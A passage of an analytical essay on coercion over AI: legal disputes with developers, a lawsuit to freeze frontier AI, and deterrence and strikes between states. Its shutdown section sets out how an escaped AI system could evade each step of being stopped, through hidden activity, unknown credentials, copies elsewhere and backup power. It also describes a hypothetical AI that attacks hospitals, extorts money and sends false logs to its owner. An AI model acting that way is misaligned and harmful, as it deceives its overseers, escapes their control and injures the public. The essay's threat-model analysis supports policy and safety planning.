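The poor mark for notice needs some defence, because Katsas and Rao found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. The department did reconsider the designation afterwards, and Anthropic had its answer by June. But Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its brief that it did not receive the determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March. The majority reportedly excused missing steps because taking them would not have changed the Secretary's decision. That may be true of the refusals, since Anthropic agreed that it trained them into Claude, but Lin thought the company could easily have corrected a basic misunderstanding about the alleged backdoors. The department also planned to keep using Claude for months,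 so it could have taken a few weeks to hear Anthropic's response.

Keeping Claude out of defence work is defensible, but even that goal did not clearly require a designation. The defence statute allows one only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth stated that they were not, but neither the government's file nor his letters to Congress describe any he considered. An obvious alternative was to let the contract end and tell contractors to use other models on defence projects. MeriTalk reported Michael as saying that by June the department was about two-thirds of the way through moving to other suppliers, with minimal disruption.

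### Asking a court to stop the companies

Courts can also restrain developers when a legislature will not act. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, SpaceXSI, to freeze the development of frontier AI. The nonprofits cited the risks of cyberattacks and catastrophe (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*).

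The nonprofits have asked a public authority to stop the companies, and the companies can answer the suit before anyone coerces them. This makes the suit the opposite of a pivotal act. It fits almost exactly Kant's rule that people may compel one another to come before a common judge.

The suit faces serious obstacles. A plaintiff in an American federal court must usually show a concrete injury that the defendant caused or is about to cause, and that the court can remedy. A catastrophe that threatens everyone is hard to fit into that requirement. To get an injunction, the plaintiffs must also show that money could not repair the harm and that a freeze would serve the public interest. Past break-ins by AI agents help show that some danger is real, but they support the case for better security and supervision more directly than the case for ending all frontier development.

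Even if the nonprofits won completely, the order would bind only the companies they had sued. Developers in China and other American companies could carry on. One judge would also be settling a question on which Congress and the president have made no law, though some of the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. These are good reasons for a court to prefer a narrow order, perhaps one forbidding a dangerous kind of test until the company shows it can contain such tests.

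A lawsuit can be useful even if the plaintiffs lose. If it survives the first motions to dismiss, they may be able to obtain internal documents and question executives under oath, which would test the companies' claims about how careful they are. Courts can also move faster than people expect. Lin issued a preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic filed its complaint, though 17 days would be far too long if a system were already out of control.

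### Could the government pull the plug?

People often assume that, if the worst came to the worst, someone could turn off the electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University, conclude that American authorities could not lawfully do so fast enough. They describe six steps for stopping a system that has escaped human control, and how each might fail:

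1. The developer or the business running the system detects the problem, unless the system hides what it is doing.
2. They disconnect it from networks and cancel its passwords, but it may hold some that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model, but copies may be running on other people's machines.
4. The operator of the data centre shuts the building down, unless the operator is unwilling or nobody can reach them. A court order could help, but it takes time.
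5. The authorities make network companies cut the building off. They would have to reach every company with a connection to it, under laws that are untested or unsuited to the task.
6. The utility cuts the power, but backup generators keep the machines running.

In two recent cases, backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. The machines running a model may also be hard to find, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it and can happen at many smaller sites.

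Colgan and colleagues focus mainly on emergencies that don't threaten civilisation, since officials facing one that did might simply ignore the law. They imagine a medium-sized company that adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and begins to extort money while sending its owner false logs. The developer that licensed the model has no control over the adapted version. Officials know roughly where the machines are, but it is unclear who may order whom to do what.

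In that situation, the paper argues, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, and cutting power from the grid is a weak fallback. It adds that a system able to copy itself elsewhere before anyone issues an order would escape anyway. This limits what any law about electricity can achieve and makes early detection more important.

### What to settle in advance

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and giving too little detail on how to carry out the decision. A law could require large data centres to have a tested way of shutting down particular machines, including those on backup power, and to keep someone on duty at all hours who must obey a valid order. It could also require licences for powerful models to specify who can shut down an adapted version. None of this requires a new power over the national grid,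 and regular drills would show whether these measures work.

Officials also need to know how much evidence justifies a shutdown. Suppose that shutting one data centre for an hour costs $2 million if the alarm is false, and that waiting an hour costs $40 million if it is true. A shutdown is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 2/42, or about 5%. At that threshold, as many as 19 out of 20 shutdowns could be mistakes, so the public should compensate the data centre and its customers. For the same reason, the order should exclude machines that hospitals rely on wherever engineers can separate them.

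Such a low standard can justify keeping a system off for an hour or a day, but not for a month, because officials should have to be more certain the longer they want to keep it off. An order could lapse after 48 hours unless a judge who has seen the evidence and heard from the company extends it.

If "national security" is enough to trigger the power, officials could use it against a company that has annoyed them. In the Pentagon dispute, for example, Hegseth could have used such a power on 27 February against a company that had just turned him down. The law should instead list conditions that an outsider could check, such as a system continuing to run after its operator has ordered it to stop. It should apply the same conditions to every developer and forbid officials to consider a company's public statements or the contracts it has refused. The official who gives the order should not work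 for a department that is negotiating with the company.

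## When states coerce other states over AI

A government that fears an AI project on its own territory can send inspectors or ask a judge to stop it. If the project is in a rival country, the government can only persuade, bargain, withhold what the rival needs, or use force. The fear is usually about superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that performs as well as people on a wide range of tasks. Some people worry that the rival would use such a system to dominate everyone else, and others worry that the rival would lose control of it.

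### From export controls to strikes

The proposed measures are of roughly four kinds, from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | Effect on the rival | Who else suffers | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | It cannot buy advanced chips or the machines that make them | Suppliers, and researchers who wanted the chips for other work | Yes |
| Sanctions | It loses trade, finance or travel | Workers and consumers | Mostly |
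| Cyber sabotage | Its project slows down or fails | Anyone who relies on the same systems | Sometimes |
| Strikes | It loses facilities and people | Staff, neighbours, and many more if a war follows | No |

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A state usually has no duty to sell chips, so this resembles the four households' refusal to buy leather from Ames, their polluting neighbour. But very few countries can make the best chips or the machines used to produce them. When those countries act together, they are more like colluding monopolists, whose refusal to deal can be coercive.

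Whether a control is justified also depends on its purpose. If it is only meant to slow the rival down, the rival can do nothing to end it. A control that will end when the rival admits inspectors is more clearly coercive, since it is tied to a demand, but it is easier to justify because the rival can meet that demand.

Harsher measures are more difficult to justify under international law. A state may take countermeasures only against a state that has broken an obligation, and no general rule forbids training a powerful AI model. A government that sabotages a rival's project therefore usually cannot justify it as a countermeasure. It would also struggle to justify a strike as self-defence, because a training run is not an armed attack. Supporters of harsher measures have responded by arguing that rivals will use them even if they are illegal, or by proposing a treaty that would forbid such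 training.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in reply. They reasoned roughly as follows:

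1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate the others, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone.
2. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop any state that tries to get there first.
3. They are able to, because an AI project is relatively easy to sabotage, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.
4. A state that understands this expects its bid for dominance to fail.
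5. So it does not make the bid.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as a description of how states already relate to one another, not as a call to attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates two claims that people often confuse: that MAIM will happen by default, and that people should try to make it more likely and more stable. According to IAPS, the original paper defended both. That doesn't make it a call to attack, since someone can want a threat to be credible while hoping that nobody ever carries it out, as supporters of nuclear deterrence do. But the second claim, unlike the first, needs a moral defence.

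A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post about the proposal, complained that it presents what its authors want as inevitable, in an attempt to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. The complaint is partly fair. If officials in two capitals keep hearing that every serious state would sabotage a rival's project, they may prepare to do so, and each side will see the other's preparations as confirmation.

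MAIM is also less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack, and an attack is usually obvious. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival builds the dangerous system, so it has to guess how close the rival is.

Deterrence may also fail for a state that values the prize highly enough. Suppose completing the project is worth *G* to it, having the project sabotaged costs it *L*, and rivals will notice and stop the project with probability *p*. The state is deterred only if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, which means

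*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 100 and *L* is 20, rivals must be able to stop the project at least 83% of the time. If *G* is 1,000, they need about 98%. So the more decisive an advantage superintelligence would bring, the more reliable the sabotage has to be. A government that expects sabotage to set it back only a few months will be even harder to deter.

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested ways to make the arrangement safer, such as building data centres far from cities, making clear which conduct would bring which response, and letting rivals inspect projects. These suggestions are worth more than the threat, because good enough inspections would let a state show that it was not making a bid for dominance.

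### A treaty with force behind it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which could take decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded.

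The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations a run uses. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the will to do this. They also admit that it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up America's lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they think an AI race is worse.

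Article XII of their draft, on "Protective Actions", covers what happens when someone builds anyway. It allows a member to act, by force if necessary, under these conditions:

- There is credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to.
- Force is a last resort, and outside emergencies milder measures such as sanctions come first.
- The action is necessary and proportionate, and is not a pretext for conquest or regime change.
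- It ends once the threat has gone.
- The coalition's Executive Council reviews it.

This rule is far stricter than MAIM, under which a rival can act on suspicion alone. Coercion must stop at a similar point as under the rules for countermeasures, but this rule also adds a reviewer. Members would also have accepted the rule in advance, so a member that secretly trained a banned model could hardly complain when others enforced it.

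Article XII also covers states that never signed, which Scher and colleagues think is necessary. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but enforced nothing elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect nearly all states to join eventually, some under pressure, and want the coalition to be able to suppress any remaining project that poses a threat.

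But a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a promise among coalition members not to treat one another's protective actions as aggression does not bind a non-member. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the non-member has attacked nobody, so this appeal reopens the dispute about preventive force.

However, if superintelligence could kill everyone, a holdout that builds it puts billions of people at risk without asking them, and refusing to sign an agreement gives it no right to do that. Buchanan's argument about people who wrongfully impose a dire risk on others fits this case better than it fits most. So non-members can be liable to some coercion if superintelligence could in fact kill everyone and their project is dangerous.

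The draft makes both conditions hard to check fairly. Its training limit is deliberately low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the permitted computing, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Anyone can already download both models. A non-member that trained a similar model would exceed the limit without being anywhere near superintelligence, so the coalition would need other evidence before it used force.

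The choice of reviewer is also a problem. At first the Executive Council would consist of the United States and China, the two states most able to carry out a protective action. If they agreed to strike a third country, they would be reviewing their own decision. If one struck the other, the Council would presumably deadlock. Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council reflects where power lies and keeps the agreement flexible. Kant would object that the will of two powerful states is still not the will of all. The draft could meet much of this objection by giving the review to states that have no large AI project and no part in the strike, and by letting the target present evidence.

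### What the CNAS study recommends

On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank close to the foreign policy establishment, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a White House national security official under Obama. The study assumes that AGI exists or is close, without predicting that it will arrive, and examines how this would affect the United States and China. Its recommendations include diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, better ways to track how close anyone is to AGI, and a scenario exercise on at what point, and how, Washington might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI.

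In the full text, Stokes lists sabotage, by infiltration or cyberattack, among the ways to stop a leading state. He also lists missiles and bombs, which he calls the final, most dangerous option. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* turned this into a recommendation to bomb. It also reported that Stokes thinks AGI is inevitable, which the study expressly avoids claiming. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, Stokes said at an online event in early September that American agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

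It is sensible for officials to ask, before a crisis, what evidence would justify a strike, because they will find it harder to lower a standard they set in advance. But the exercise can also make an unthinkable act seem like one option among several, especially if nobody in the room is assigned to argue that no available evidence would be enough. William Hartung, an arms analyst at a Washington non-profit, said that actually bombing Chinese data centres over their possible future uses would be extremely reckless.

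Chinese readers had no reason to treat the study as an academic exercise. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, an editorial in a state-run newspaper, called talk of such strikes indistinguishable from terrorism. It misread a remark Stokes had made about how officials once learned about nuclear weapons. He said the task was to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", and the editorial took this as an admission that he had wanted to change policy from the start. But the editorial also warned that the world's digital order would collapse if any country could label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. An American official would probably say the same if a Chinese think tank close to the government published a similar study.

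### How likely is a war?

Nobody has a reliable probability for a war over AI, but the political scientist Robert Powell's 2006 account of shifts in power helps explain when one might become tempting. States usually have reason to bargain, because war destroys things that both sides could have kept. But a state that will soon be much stronger cannot credibly promise to honour today's bargain after its power has grown. Roughly, the weakening state is tempted to attack when the coming shift in power is larger than what both sides together would lose by fighting.

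Suppose a state now expects to get half of whatever it disputes with its rival, but only a tenth once the rival has superintelligence, a shift of 40 percentage points. If a limited strike would do the two sides damage equivalent to 10 points, attacking looks attractive. If it would start a nuclear war, the damage would exceed the value of anything in dispute. The temptation to strike therefore depends mainly on whether leaders believe a strike would stay limited and how large a shift they expect. A leader who thinks the rival is about to end his country's independence may even accept some risk of nuclear war.

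CNAS gives a reason to expect a smaller shift. A state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence at a reasonable cost compared with other ways of getting them, and it might not always succeed. A state that expects its rival to gain power gradually has time to adapt and much less reason to attack.

The one close precedent among great powers is the American debate in the early 1960s over whether to attack China's nuclear sites. American officials feared that China would soon have a nuclear bomb, and Mao Zedong had spoken calmly of losing half of humanity in a nuclear war. The United States sounded out the Soviet Union about joint pressure or action. A State Department study argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China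 test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one the next month and has never used a nuclear weapon in war.

This is one case, and the United States kept an enormous nuclear advantage afterwards. It might have no such advantage after losing a race to superintelligence. Still, the officials who wanted to strike thought a catastrophe was quite likely, and it did not happen.

### Less coercive routes

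Much of the argument for coercion assumes that the alternative is to race to build superintelligence, but racing could provoke an attack. People who favour racing think superintelligence could defeat a great power's armed forces. If so, other great powers have good reason to attack the project. The racing state avoids this danger only if they do not understand what it is building, cannot see it, or think they might win the race themselves. Data centres of this size are hard to keep secret, and if rivals think they might win, the racing state might lose. It may also lose control of the superintelligence it builds, which its own army would be no better able to stop than a rival's.

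The argument is most persuasive to people who accept its first premise. Someone who expects AI to be merely very useful can keep competing without inviting an attack. The argument supports an agreement that both sides can check. It is not a reason for one state to stop while its rival continues, since that would leave the state exposed to whatever the rival builds.

States will probably find it easiest to agree before anyone deploys such a system, while each still thinks it might come second and so has a reason to want limits on the winner. They could agree, for instance, that neither will deploy a system above a certain level until outsiders have tested it, and that the first to succeed will share medicines and other civilian benefits. CNAS thinks the prospects for talks have improved since the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives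 to set up a channel.

The leading state can also show restraint without waiting for an agreement. Some researchers recommend that the United States decide not to threaten its adversaries' existence, even if it acquires AI that would let it do so. If the adversaries believed this, they would lose their reason for a preventive attack. Powell's problem applies here too, because a promise about how one will use overwhelming power is easy to break later. The promise is more believable if the state gives something up now to keep it. It could admit foreign inspectors, keep certain systems out of its armed forces, or avoid work that would let it disarm a rival's nuclear forces. These steps wouldn't prove that the state will keep its promise, but a rival doesn't need proof to decide against risking war.

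Eric Drexler, an engineer who has long written about advanced AI, argues that states should want different things if AI can make everyone vastly richer, because taking the whole gain would be worth little more than taking a secure share. Suppose two states each have one unit of wealth, AI will raise the total to 2,000, and each doubling of a state's wealth is worth the same to it. An even split gives each state about 10 doublings, while seizing everything gives the winner about 11. If a failed attempt would leave a state where it started, it should try only if it is more than 91% sure of success. It should require even better odds if failure could mean nuclear war.

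The calculation treats power as if it were wealth. A government may care less about being rich than about whether its rival could one day give it orders, and no amount of wealth makes up for that. So even a generous split needs arrangements that stop either side from later taking the other's share.

A state can also press another to join an arrangement that protects both, which Drexler calls "coercive cooperation". Whether this is justified depends largely on whether the state applying the pressure accepts the same rules. Withholding chips from a country until it admits inspectors is much easier to defend if those inspectors also visit the laboratories of the country withholding the chips. Kant allowed individuals in a state of nature to coerce each other in a similar way, but he would not have let states do so by force. Chip controls at least don't use force.

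### Four months from superintelligence

Suppose Tovia and Marren are both nuclear powers with large AI projects. Tovia's intelligence agencies tell its president that Marren is about four months from superintelligence. They have satellite pictures of a huge new data centre, records of chip purchases, and an intercepted message in which the head of Marren's main laboratory promises results "by spring". Talks on a joint halt collapsed last week, and each side blames the other. Tovia's generals propose to destroy three data centres.

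The president should first consider what the evidence can show. The pictures and purchases show how much computing power Marren has, but very little about what its models can do. The head of the laboratory may be exaggerating to keep his budget. CNAS warns that AGI might not arrive at a distinct moment or in a way outsiders could observe.

In the real world, analysts disagree about whether China is serious about AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, a 2025 analysis by Matthew Johnson, argues from Communist Party sources and policy documents that it is. *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a post about an article in the Chinese army's newspaper, objects that Johnson leans heavily on a Chinese term that can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Other researchers have found that Chinese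 policy documents rarely mention AGI, though one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, acknowledged that he could not see into the defence sector. Since specialists disagree this much about published documents, Tovia should be careful about inferring a country's aims from one intercepted message.

The strike also prevents a catastrophe only if several separate claims are all true. Say the president thinks it 60% likely that Marren is months away from finishing its system. If it is, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the finished system would cause a catastrophe. If it would, she gives the strike a 40% chance of preventing this, since Marren might have copies elsewhere or rebuild in secret, as Iraq did after Osirak. The chance that the strike prevents a catastrophe is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%. Her agencies may be telling her only about the first of these probabilities.

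The threat is not imminent in Webster's sense, because there is plenty of time to deliberate. Dipert would reply that Tovia may act before its last chance passes, even if the harm comes later. Tovia has a better case for this reply than most states have had. Somebody has to decide to use a nuclear bomb, and the other side can try to deter that decision. A superintelligence that escaped control could do harm without anyone in Marren deciding that it should, so Tovia's last chance might be the day before the system was finished. This argument excuses Tovia from waiting, but Tovia still has to show that the system is dangerous and that nothing milder would work.

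Last week's collapse does not show that. Tovia could give its evidence to Marren's own scientists, ask a third country to mediate, or offer to pause its own project first, for a month and under inspection. It could also tighten export controls while it waits, although the chips Marren already has will keep working.

Tovia could also copy the system. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. If Tovia mainly fears domination, theft might restore the balance without killing anyone. If it fears that nobody can control superintelligence, a second copy would make things worse. The president therefore cannot know which measures are necessary until she decides which danger she is trying to prevent.

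The risk of escalation is the main reason to reject the strike. Marren's officers would see missiles coming and could not be sure that they carried conventional warheads, or that the data centres were the only targets. They might fear that Tovia meant to destroy their nuclear forces next. Even if Marren understood exactly what Tovia was doing, its leaders would be under great pressure to hit back. TechRadar quotes Stokes as saying that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". That seems plausible if the damage is confined to one laboratory, but much less so if it spreads to systems that Marren uses to run its hospitals or to watch for a nuclear attack.

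The same argument applies to Marren, whose president has satellite pictures of Tovia's data centres and a boastful message from one of Tovia's executives. If Tovia may strike on this evidence, so may Marren, and each has more reason to hurry because it expects the other to reason the same way. IAPS points out that the logic of MAIM applies to any pair of rivals, and that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage others because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Tovia can break the symmetry only by doing something that Marren will not. A government that wants to bomb its rival's project while continuing its own is trying to win the race. But if Tovia stops its own project, opens its data centres to inspectors and offers Marren the same terms, outsiders can see which side refuses.

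The people in Marren's data centres also have moral claims. A researcher who knowingly builds something that could kill everyone may be more responsible for the threat than a conscript is for a war, but many researchers will sincerely believe they are making it safe. A night cleaner bears no responsibility for the threat. Large data centres also often serve customers who have no connection with AI. Data centres have already been hit in war. In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States, Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. If the strike on Marren led to nuclear war, most of the dead would be people who had never heard of the laboratory, many of them in countries that had no part in the dispute.

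Even if the war stayed small, the strike would be hard to review afterwards because it would destroy the best evidence of what Marren had been building. Like other actors without a common judge, Tovia could leave a dated statement of its evidence with a neutral country. But if the strike led to a nuclear war, there might be no one left to review that statement.

On these facts, Tovia should not strike or sabotage the project, though the case against limited sabotage is less clear and would weaken if independent evidence confirmed that the project was unsafe. Tovia may restrict exports, publish what it knows and press hard for inspections on both sides. The answer could change if a system in Marren had already escaped and was attacking other countries, and Marren could not stop it. Tovia would then be responding to a present threat, so its force would not be preventive. Even then, it should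 offer Marren help first and limit any action to the machines involved.

### Where believers and doubters part

Some readers will think this answer far too cautious. To them, if superintelligence will probably kill everyone, the risk of nuclear war looks acceptable, because a nuclear war would leave survivors. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, and that this is unacceptable, since governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task, so most respondents gave a lower figure. Nobody can check these estimates against a record, because they concern something that has never happened.

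The case for the strike depends heavily on such figures. As a rough calculation, suppose the strike carries a 10% chance of a nuclear war that kills 500 million people, or 50 million expected deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the strike would save more lives than it took, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points. People with the same values may therefore judge it very differently. Someone who thinks it would cut the risk from 50% to 45% will find the case overwhelming, while someone who thinks it would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points will find the strike monstrous.

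Much of the dispute is therefore factual. People disagree about whether current methods can produce superintelligence, how soon, whether anyone could control it, whether bombing would stop its development or push it into secrecy, and how a nuclear power would respond. Evidence could in principle change these beliefs. In a December article, CNAS (2025) urged humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible or how it would affect humanity. That uncertainty is a reason not to start a war based on a confident prediction. It also doesn't show that the danger is small, so even people who doubt the danger have a reason to support inspections.

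Even if everyone accepted the same numbers, people would still disagree about whether a small chance of preventing extinction can justify killing people who are not liable to be killed. Someone who simply adds up expected deaths will say yes at 0.6 points, or at even less if she also counts the future people who would never be born. Someone who agrees with McMahan or Dipert will want much better evidence first, however large the threat. People would also disagree about whether living under a foreign power that has superintelligence would be bad enough to compare with extinction, and about whether one government may risk the lives of people in other countries who have no vote in the decision.

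Two people who disagree about a strike can find out whether they differ over facts or morals by asking each other what probability of an AI disaster would change their minds. If the doubter would support a strike at 50% and the believer would oppose one at 1%, they mostly disagree about the facts. If the doubter would oppose a strike at any probability, the disagreement is moral, and more research on AI will not settle it.

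On the believers' view, a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill the people of the country that built it along with everyone else. Marren's leaders would then have the same interest in stopping as Tovia's and would be mistaken about the danger, so persuasion is more promising than it would be in a contest for domination. A laboratory in Tovia would also be as dangerous to Tovians as one in Marren, and Tovia's government can close the one in Tovia without a missile strike.
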